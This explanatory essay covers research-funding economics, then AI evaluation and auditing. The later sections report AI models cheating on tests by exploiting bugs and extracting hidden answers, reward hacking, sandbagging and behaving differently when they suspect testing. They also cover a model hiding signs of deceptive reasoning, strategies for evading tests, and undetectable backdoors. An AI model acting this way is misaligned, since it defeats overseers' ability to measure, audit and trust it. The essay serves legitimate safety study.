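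A funder who commits to both steps at the start spends $110 million for an expected return of $100 million, losing $10 million on average. With staged funding, the funder pays for one step at a time and can stop after each. The first $10 million then buys a 20 per cent chance of gaining $400 million, for an average profit of $70 million. Staging improves the average result by $80 million because it saves the $100 million cost of the second step in the four cases out of five where the first step fails. It also lowers the break-even probability of the first step succeeding from 22 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

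These figures assume that the first step passes every good project and no bad ones. If it also passes a quarter of the bad ones, the average profit falls from $70 million to $50 million. If it passes seven eighths of them, the average profit falls to zero. Before agreeing to fund a project in stages, a funder should therefore ask how often a bad project would pass the first step.

### Projects worth starting but not worth finishing

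Most research produces information gradually. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models a project that incurs costs throughout but pays off only when it is complete. As work proceeds, the funder learns more about the final benefit and can stop at any time.

Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The benefit follows a normal distribution, and σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so halving the cost to completion also halves the uncertainty. The funder should then continue as long as

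C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right side is the average of Y over the cases where Y is at least μ. If finishing is expected to cost $100 million, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
| $50 million | $79 million |
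| $100 million | $30 million |
| $125 million | About zero |
| $200 million | −$104 million |

In the last row, the funder should spend money on a project that would probably do harm if completed. This makes sense because the funder will complete it only if the results along the way are good. Roberts and Weitzman compare this to an oil company that expects to lose money on a well. A cheap seismic survey can still be worth buying, because the company will drill only if the results are encouraging.

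The rule assumes that a team learns at the same pace as it spends. Roberts and Weitzman chose that assumption partly as a compromise, because economists disagreed about whether uncertainty usually falls faster or slower than the remaining cost. If a team can test its method only after spending nine tenths of the budget, the right to stop is worth little. A funder can sometimes change this by asking the team to start with the part most likely to fail, even if another order would be more convenient.

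### A threshold for stopping

Many projects have no informative first step. Researchers keep trying, and each year they either succeed or don't. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a choice of this kind, between a safe option and a risky one that may be good or bad. A good risky option succeeds at random times, at a constant average rate, and a bad one never succeeds.

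Suppose research costs c a year, succeeds at a yearly rate λ if the method is feasible, and ends with a prize worth V. If the funder's current belief in feasibility is p, another year brings an expected gain of roughly pλV. The funder should continue while this exceeds c, which means while

p > c/(λV)

Looking one year ahead is enough here. Without a success, p can only fall, so a year of research that isn't worth funding now won't be worth funding later.

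Each year without success multiplies the odds of feasibility by e^(−λ). With c of $20 million, λ of 0.1 and V of $2 billion, the threshold is 0.1. A funder who starts at 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1 and stops when they reach 1 to 9, which takes ln 9/0.1, or about 22 years:

| Years without success | Belief in feasibility | Expected gain from another year, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $80 million |
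| 5 | 38% | $56 million |
| 10 | 27% | $34 million |
| 15 | 18% | $16 million |
| 20 | 12% | $4 million |
| 22 | 10% | About zero |

By then the funder has spent about $440 million. If the method is feasible, there is an 11 per cent chance that the research has failed to find it, so a funder following even the best stopping rule will sometimes abandon a method that would have worked.

A lower success rate raises the threshold but can also lengthen the search. If λ is 0.05, the threshold doubles to 0.2, but the funder takes about 28 years to reach it because each failed year provides less evidence. If λ is 0.02, the threshold is 0.5 and the research should never start.

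The prize must include the value of everything that a first success makes possible. In Keller and colleagues' model, a good option keeps producing successes. If further successes worth $2 billion each arrived at the same rate as the first, and research still cost $20 million a year, they would bring in an average of $180 million a year after costs. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that adds $6 billion to the prize and lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.025.

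The constant rate is the weakest assumption. In Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, the chance that another dollar brings success falls as spending accumulates, so the funder should stop sooner. Suppose the belief is still 50 per cent and the prize $2 billion, but a feasible method would cost between $10 million and $10 billion, with probability spread evenly over the logarithm of the cost. The next dollar stops being worthwhile after about $183 million, or nine years at $20 million a year. The funder stops then because finding the method would probably cost too much. It still gives the method a 37 per cent chance of being feasible, so it has no reason to announce that the method is impossible.

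The funder can also use either threshold to decide how often to hold reviews. A review is useful if its result might change the decision. In the example with a constant rate, lack of success alone cannot justify stopping until two decades have passed, so annual reviews before then are worthwhile only if they might reveal something else, such as a broken assumption or a better alternative. If a review costs $200,000 and stopping would save $4 million, the review must have at least a 5 per cent chance of leading the funder to stop to justify its cost. Because people tend to persist too long, the funder should write the threshold down before the work begins.

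### Waiting for someone else to pay

When several funders can see each other's results, each has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose ten companies would each gain $200 million from a method, or $2 billion in total, and the research costs $20 million a year with a success rate of 0.1. A company that counts only its own gain has a threshold of 1, so it would not pay even if it were certain the method was feasible. A foundation that counts everyone's gain would continue until its belief fell to 0.1.

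Keller and colleagues show that this problem persists even when each funder would start alone. In the equilibrium where all funders behave alike, the group stops at the same belief as a single funder would, although a cooperating group would go on longer. With the repeated successes described above, a lone funder stops when the believed probability that the option is good falls to 2.5 per cent, while five cooperating funders would stop at about 0.6 per cent, because one success would show all five that the option is good.

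Keller and colleagues found that funders learn faster when they share the costly part of the search more evenly, which they can do by taking turns. For example, a foundation could offer to pay for one year of work if a company pays for the next.

### Several approaches at once

A funder with two designs for the same method can try them together or one after the other. Suppose the foundation has two designs for its audit, each costing $3 million, taking two years and having an independent 5 per cent chance of success. Either would be worth $200 million, and a second working audit would add nothing. Trying them one after the other saves $3 million if the first design works, which has a one in 20 chance, so the expected saving is $150,000. But a success with the second design would then arrive two years later. If that delay reduces the audit's value by more than about 1.6 per cent, the foundation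 should fund both designs at once.

Funding two teams in sequence can be better if the second can learn from the first. If studying the first failure would raise the second design's chance of success from 5 to 8 per cent, working in sequence is better unless the delay destroys more than about 38 per cent of the value. A funder should therefore ask what the second team would do differently if it knew how the first had failed.

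Nelson (1959) studied parallel R&D for the United States Air Force in a RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He found the case for it clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. He added that the early stages must remove much of the uncertainty, because the funder runs several designs in order to choose among them.

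For example, suppose that each design has an even chance of being good, that a $1 million prototype shows whether it is, and that a good design is worth $60 million but costs $30 million to complete. One prototype gives an expected profit of $14 million. Four give about $24 million, because at least one is very likely to be good. A fifth would add slightly less expected value than it costs. If prototypes cost $10 million each, the funder should build only one.

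Funders can also combine the two strategies by trying a few designs at once, studying the results and then trying a few more. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) found that such combinations were more profitable than purely parallel work.

### Which approach to try first

If a funder can try only one approach at a time, the best one to try first may not be the most valuable. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product. One technology, alpha, costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The other, omega, costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. The company will use only one of them, and the interest rate is 10 per cent per period.

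The company should develop omega first, for an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with alpha, even though alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Starting with omega is better because the company never needs to pay for alpha if omega succeeds and can still turn to alpha if it fails.

Weitzman's general rule gives each option a "reservation price", the certain reward that would leave the funder indifferent between taking that reward and trying the option. The funder tries the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every option left. For an option that costs c and brings a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the reservation price, without discounting, is

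R − c/p

If every option would bring the same reward, the funder should begin with the one that offers the highest probability of success per dollar. This agrees with Peirce's advice to start with cheap tests, even of unlikely hypotheses. When rewards differ and two options have the same expected profit, the funder should first try the one less likely to succeed.

The reservation price is $140 million for the foundation's $200 million audit, which costs $3 million to try and has a 5 per cent chance of success. It is $50 million for the $60 million test of one kind of unintended objective, which costs $1 million to try and has a 10 per cent chance. If the foundation can afford both and would use only the better result, it should try the audit first, although the test has the higher expected value per dollar. But the order matters far less than having the money to try both. Starting with the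 audit is worth $11.75 million and starting with the test $11.70 million, because whichever comes first will probably fail and the foundation will then try the other.

The rule also leaves out much of what makes research hard to manage. Weitzman's list of omissions includes parallel work, abandoning an option halfway, a fixed deadline, and options whose chances are related.

### When projects fail together

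Related chances can ruin a portfolio that looks well spread. If a funder backs 20 independent projects that each have a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent. Now suppose all 20 depend on one premise, which has a 30 per cent probability of being true. Each project still has a 5 per cent chance overall, made up of a 1 in 6 chance if the premise is true and none if it is false. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one is only 29 per cent:

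| Number of projects | All independent | All dependent on one premise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 29% |
| 40 | 87% | 30% |

Doubling the programme from 20 to 40 projects raises the chance of at least one success by 23 percentage points if the projects are independent, but by less than one point if they share a premise. When they share a premise, the funder gains much more by varying the premises than by adding projects. If the same 20 projects are split equally between two independent premises, each 30 per cent likely to be true, the chance of at least one success is 44 per cent. With four such premises, it is 55 per cent.

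Funders may overlook a shared premise because different teams can describe the same idea in different terms. Separate teams may choose similar approaches without copying each other. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, observe that many of the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are publicly known. A funder can check for shared premises by comparing the assumptions applicants list and counting how many projects depend on each.

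If most of the projects depend on the same premise, the funder should test it before paying for them. Twenty projects at $3 million each cost $60 million. If the premise has a 30 per cent chance of being true and a $2 million experiment can reliably test it, the expected cost falls to $20 million with the same chance of success, because the funder pays for the projects only if the premise is true.

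Without such an experiment, each failure is evidence against the remaining projects. After nine failures, the probability of the premise falls from 30 to about 8 per cent, and the next project's chance of success falls from 5 to about 1.3 per cent. That is below the 1.5 per cent needed to justify a $3 million project with a $200 million prize, so the funder should cancel the other eleven. If the projects were independent, nine failures would be no reason to cancel the others. Reviewers who examine each project separately would miss this difference.

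### Evidence from funders

The calculations assume that researchers behave the same way however the funder treats failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this assumption by comparing biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction. It appointed them for five years at a time and usually renewed them at least once. The comparison group mostly relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which set shorter terms and expected applicants to define their projects in advance.

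After adjustment for earlier achievements, HHMI support increased a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39 per cent, and of papers among the most cited 1 per cent by an estimated 96 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their own least cited earlier work. The increase in both successes and flops suggests that they took greater risks. But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it gave them generous funding as well as freedom, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from tolerance of failure.

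The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the United States government, manages its projects much more closely. Teams agree technical milestones with a programme director, report every quarter, and can lose their funding if they fall behind. The National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations* (2017) found that the agency had ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 per cent. On average, directors extended projects by half a year and increased their budgets by $0.2 million, compared with an average award of $2.3 million.

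Directors rated 7 per cent of project quarters red, meaning that the team had missed major milestones and might not recover. About a third of red ratings improved by the next quarter, and some projects with several red quarters in a row went on to finish. The National Academies took this as a reason to let directors decide whether to end a project, instead of automatically ending any project after two red quarters. But the ratings are imperfect evidence of recovery, since directors could change or remove a milestone that a team was unlikely to meet. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted.

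*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to study how directors responded to results. Directors changed projects, especially their timelines, more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that directors had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that directors mostly cut weaker projects, although the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that directors expanded budgets and timelines more often than they reduced them, and were far more likely to end projects that missed major milestones.

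Early termination probably saved little money directly. If the 25 projects were of typical size and directors ended them halfway through on average, the saving was about $65,000 per project across all 440. To be worth their cost, frequent reviews must therefore do most of their good by improving the projects that continue. Most ARPA-E projects also last only two or three years, so funding that a review would have stopped ends soon anyway.

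The agency takes more of its risk when it chooses projects. It would have rejected about half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 if it had ranked proposals by their average review score. In a later paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tended to choose proposals on which reviewers disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance. This supports looking at each reviewer's score, though short-term performance is a poor guide to rare, very large successes.

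### Did the risky programme pay?

A newer National Academies review of ARPA-E was favourable. According to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, the agency had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 companies that raised a further $15.2 billion from private equity investors. Grist reports that the projects produced more than 1,400 patents, and that funded projects were much more likely than rejected ones to obtain patents and later investment.

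The comparison with rejected projects favours the agency, since directors try to reject the weaker ones. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* describes an earlier study in which the choice of comparison group mattered. The study followed 25 young companies that the agency had funded in 2010. They patented at about twice the rate of similar clean-energy companies. In business success, measured by survival, investment and sale or stock-market listing, they did better than rejected applicants but not significantly better than other clean-energy companies. With only 25 funded companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

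The $15.2 billion is money that investors have spent or will spend on further development, not a return on the agency's $4.2 billion, and some of it would have gone to similar companies anyway. The benefit to society depends on whether the technologies eventually work and sell. *Funding Breakthrough Research* points out that nobody can measure how often a programme produces one-in-a-thousand ideas before politicians have to decide on its budget.

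### Tolerating failure while keeping milestones

Staged funding saves money by ending disappointing projects, but the threat of cancellation can make researchers choose safer ones. Suppose a team can pursue a bold design with a 20 per cent chance of a $500 million success, or a modest one with an 80 per cent chance of a $100 million success. The funder should prefer the bold design because its expected value is $100 million, compared with $80 million for the modest one. But if the team keeps its jobs only by succeeding, it will prefer the modest design.

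The economist Gustavo Manso, one of the researchers in the HHMI study, has argued that strict termination and payment for short-term results suit work that improves known methods, but that the search for new methods needs tolerance of early failure and a long time horizon. Most research on unproven methods is a search for new ones, so his argument seems to count against milestones.

According to *Funding Breakthrough Research*, ARPA-E's programme directors do much of the exploring by choosing neglected areas and controversial projects, and need not treat every failure as a mistake. They can then hold each team to specific targets. This works only where somebody can set measurable intermediate goals, so the paper considers it unsuitable for basic research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military agency on which ARPA-E was modelled, mostly backed able people in the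 1960s and 1990s, but emphasised strict reviews in the mid-1970s and from 2001 to 2008. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

A funder can reduce the conflict by counting a convincing negative result as a milestone met. It can also end a project but keep paying the people who worked on it, as HHMI's policy of funding "people, not projects" suggests.

That guarantee reduces the savings from stopping. In the example at the start of this section, suppose half of the $100 million for the second step is salaries, which the funder promises to pay even if the first step fails. If the researchers produce nothing else of value in that time, the average profit falls from $70 million to $30 million. The promise pays for itself only if it encourages work that is bold or honest enough to raise the first step's chance of revealing a good method from 20 to about 29 per cent. With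 a shorter guarantee that covers only $10 million of salaries, the chance needs to rise only to 22 per cent.

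## What can AI evaluations and audits not yet establish, and could any method?

The foundation's advisers gave its audit a 25 to 50 per cent chance of being feasible. Whether that estimate is reasonable depends on how far existing methods fall short and whether there is good reason to think no method could do better.

A test can show that an AI system has an ability, but it can rarely show that the system lacks one. A system that fails to write a program that breaks into a computer may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly or given it the wrong tools. It may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, note that tests of a system that does this can still set a lower limit on its abilities, but not an upper one.

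Good behaviour is also hard to establish. Suppose a system gets through 1,000 test cases without doing any harm. If the cases are a random sample of real use, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the system does harm in less than about 0.3 per cent of uses. Over 10 million uses, that allows up to about 30,000 harmful ones. In practice the cases are never quite a random sample, because people find new uses for a system after its release and the system may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

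### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even successes can be hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But the system often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

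| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Scoring the attempts as failures may understate the system's ability, since it might have solved some tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes overstates it, because real work seldom comes with a hidden answer. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still concluded that the system could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but METR relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, and its own measurement did little to support the conclusion.

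METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious. OpenAI had noticed and reported bad incidents, so it would probably notice worse ones too. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

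According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was among the best. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs in one test environment, and in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a low rate of cheating in a recognisable test is weak evidence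 of how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, is easier to measure than its effects. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test record was rated more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use 76 to 89 per cent of the time. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best among each company's models.

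Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because the models had been asked directly. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The model that had produced the record also accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real use, and questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another.

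A model's recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the model may then behave better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their decisions in comparable real situations and found that all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in a test of whether models respect warnings, success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in the anonymised programming sessions the researchers matched with it.

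The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. When it thought it had to resist malicious instructions, it succeeded in only 22.8 per cent, perhaps because it took the warning for an attacker's trick. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this experimentally, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it. The tests only approximately matched real sessions, and six models are a small sample.

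Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten other models, most of them older, followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference was about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Evaluators could add a safety margin if they knew that tests always made a system look better than it is, but they can't when they don't know the direction of the error.

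Developers' own reports do not always establish whether a model behaves better or worse when it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the model's internal workings suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema found almost no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

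### What auditors can and cannot detect at each level

An audit can draw on more than tests. Brundage and colleagues define their four levels of assurance partly by what auditors would see and what they could still miss:

| Level | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months with the system's outputs and written reasoning | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
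| 2. Moderate | Months, with some access to the system's interior, training logs and staff | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| 3. High | Years, with white-box access to every model and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | At least "very difficult" |
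| 4. Very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | "Infeasible" |

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched the lowest level. It could use the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI did not use this right to change METR's conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

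The levels mainly describe how well auditors could catch a company that tries to mislead them. The foundation's problem is partly different, because an honest company may not know that its system has an unintended objective. White-box access lets auditors look for such an objective but doesn't give them a way to recognise it. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a third-level audit could be wrong because of unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. So auditors could reach the higher levels and the foundation could still lack the audit it wants. If it trusts the developer, it may not need hardware checks and surprise inspections.

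### Exercises with planted objectives

The best evidence that such an audit is feasible comes from exercises in which one group plants an objective in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated scorers used in training, even where those scorers were wrong. They gave four teams three days to find out what was unusual about the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This suggests access was important, but an exercise with four teams and one model can't show which kind of access mattered.

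*AuditBench*, which uses 56 models, gives a less encouraging picture of white-box access. The most successful tool used a second model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the audited model's internals. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess. They made hardly any difference on models trained on demonstrations. One tool, meant to make a model more honest, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

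Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the AI agent that ran the audit. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate evidence from noise, or failed to form a useful hypothesis from the evidence. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent might do better with the same tools. But the models it investigated were also weaker than today's best, and the best tool lost most of its advantage on models trained on demonstrations when they were trained more strongly not to confess.

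Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could clear harmless models as well as find those that were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and gave the three harmless ones odd behavior to confuse the auditors. The auditing team had 160 person-hours to examine the models' outputs and activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

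The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. With so few models, bad luck could explain some of this. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one of the five right about 19 per cent of the time. But the auditors put in considerable effort, and methods that had mostly worked on simpler models in a trial game failed here.

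False alarms can make an audit much less useful even when it catches most faults. Suppose one system in ten has an unintended objective, and an audit flags 80 per cent of these but also 20 per cent of the harmless systems. Out of 1,000 systems, it would flag 80 correctly and 180 wrongly. Only about 31 per cent of the flags would be correct, so a developer might soon start to ignore them.

In the same exercise, training a model on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell the two apart. But a developer who only wants to measure a system's abilities accurately doesn't need to know whether it had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, though they warn that models with more complex reasons for underperforming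 may resist it.

Neither the successes nor the failures transfer directly to objectives that arise by accident, because in all these exercises people planted the behaviour on purpose. A team that trains a model to fool auditors may produce something harder to detect than ordinary training would. But a single narrow objective that a model was deliberately trained on may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned. Nobody has a set of naturally occurring hidden objectives to check this against, so the exercises mostly support the claim that an audit can find some objectives.

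### Is a fake world harder to build than to see through?

Kovařík's research group doubts that more realistic tests can solve the problem for the most capable systems. *The Argument*, the group's summary of its position, points out that a system can behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that a situation is real and that nobody will notice in time, so it does not have to recognise tests.

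When tests are rare, a system that is only fairly good at spotting them can still identify many real tasks with near certainty. Suppose one in 100 of a system's tasks is a test, and the system detects signs of testing in 90 per cent of tests but also in 15 per cent of real tasks. When it detects none, the task is real about 99.9 per cent of the time. If half of its tasks were tests, that figure would fall to about 89 per cent.

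The consequences for testing can be severe. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that runs a coding system on 1,000 tests, releases it only if it never inserts a security flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, there is an even chance that the system is "misaligned", here meaning that it aims to insert flaws. What a perfect test record shows depends on how such a system behaves:

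| Assumption about a misaligned system | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that a system that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| It inserts a flaw 1 per cent of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| It acts strategically but cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% |
| It acts strategically and can tell them apart | 100% | 50% |

In the middle case, the system gains most by inserting a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks, which leads to about ten flaws after release. With ten times as many tests, it would still have about a 37 per cent chance of passing, but the expected number of flaws after release would fall to about one. In the last case, the company learns nothing from the tests, however many it runs.

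The group conjectures that for complex tasks, building a consistent test environment is fundamentally harder than recognizing it as a test. A system needs details such as current prices, live data and a company's files to do its work, and the same details let it recognize that a situation is real. Leaving them out makes the task impossible, but an evaluator who invents them must keep them all consistent, while the system has to find only one mistake.

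*Entanglement*, another of the group's pages, explains why some tasks would remain easy to test. Someone can ask for holiday suggestions and leave out most details, and the request will still be useful and unsuspicious. But a tax return with missing invoices is wrong, and if the person asking doesn't seem to care, the request looks like a test. The hardest cases to test include helping to develop the next generation of AI. Only a leading AI company might be able to build a convincing test of that, because it could use its own real situation.

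Nobody has proved the conjecture. *Open Problems* says the group has no satisfactory formal definition of how much information a task requires. The group also has to decide whether a convincing test must survive one question or a long interaction. Even with good definitions, it would need a proof, and related results in computer science are mixed. People can hide a planted solution from every efficient method in some kinds of puzzle but not in others.

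The evidence for the conjecture is also mixed. OpenAI gives it some support. According to Infobae, the company says that even a simulation based on real conversations can be recognisable if the simulated tools return inconsistent results, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. But real use also involves errors, unfinished files and strange requests. In the study of warnings, 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but also 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones, led to reasoning in which the model identified the situation as a test. A model that treated every inconsistency as proof of a test would often be wrong, and evaluators may need only enough realism to keep it unsure.

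The group says its conjecture would be wrong if someone could, with few resources, generate fake environments for complex tasks that fooled the best AI detectors. It has sketched, but not run, one such experiment, which would test whether a fake internet can make an AI system believe the date is a week later than it really is.

Other key questions concern the systems themselves. If developers could limit a system's awareness of its situation without making it less useful, much of the worry would disappear, but the group sees no way to do this. It also asks whether punishing deception during training leads to honesty or to better deception, and cites an OpenAI model that learned to hide the signs of deceptive reasoning while keeping the behaviour. That one case shows that training can lead to better deception, but not how often it does.

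The group thinks cooperative evaluation may still work even if the conjecture is true. Kovařík observes in *Evaluation as a (Cooperation-Enabling?) Tool* (2025) that most evaluations of people work because the person wants something from them, as a candidate in a job interview wants the job. An AI system that stood to gain from being trusted might similarly accept restrictions or make its reasoning easy to check. Evaluation then lets the parties establish trust with a smaller commitment. In the group's example, a promise to spend $100 on a test replaces a credible threat of a $100,000 punishment.

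This would help the foundation least when a system has an objective that the audit would expose, which is the foundation's main worry. Such a system has little to gain from an honest result and could appear to cooperate while undermining the audit. The group lists this as an open problem and has not identified conditions that would prevent it.

*The Argument* claims that evaluating AI will be at most as reliable as evaluating people for similar qualities, such as trustworthiness, which seems too strong. Auditors can copy an AI system, repeat a test a thousand times, read the system's internal activity and retrain it to see what changes. An interviewer can't do the equivalent with a human candidate. Kovařík and colleagues reply that training may favour internal patterns that don't alert the auditors' tools, which is possible but not inevitable. They themselves write that the evidence for testing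 eventually becoming ineffective is "far from conclusive".

### Theorems about containment and hidden behaviour

Some limits on auditing have been proved mathematically. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof builds on Turing's result that no test can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program, one can write a second that runs the first and then does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when the first one stops, so a perfect test for harm would also determine which programs stop, which Turing showed is impossible.

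Like Turing's theorem, this one applies only to a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. An auditor examines one system at a time and can answer "I don't know", in which case the developer can decline to release the system. The theorem also doesn't cover systems with limited memory and running time, but checking every input to such a system is rarely practical. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect audit that works on every system, which is more than the foundation wants, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to audit a single system.

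A result from cryptography is closer to the foundation's problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a dishonest developer who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and gives it a secret behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. The paper proves that the developer can do this so that nobody with black-box access could find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original in any realistic amount of time. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, and everyday internet security depends on them.

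Black-box auditors can't reach certainty by asking a finite number of questions, but that limit alone would still allow them a high probability of being right. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that auditors can't rely on even this when the developer is malicious and skilled. Asking more or better questions would not help, because finding the secret behaviour would be as hard as forging a digital signature.

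White-box access defeats that construction in its basic form, since an auditor who examined the model's internals could notice the added machinery. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for one special training method, the developer can hide the behaviour even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. That method sets part of the model at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest developer replaces the random numbers with others that look just as random but contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. Nobody has proved the same for the way companies train today's leading language models.

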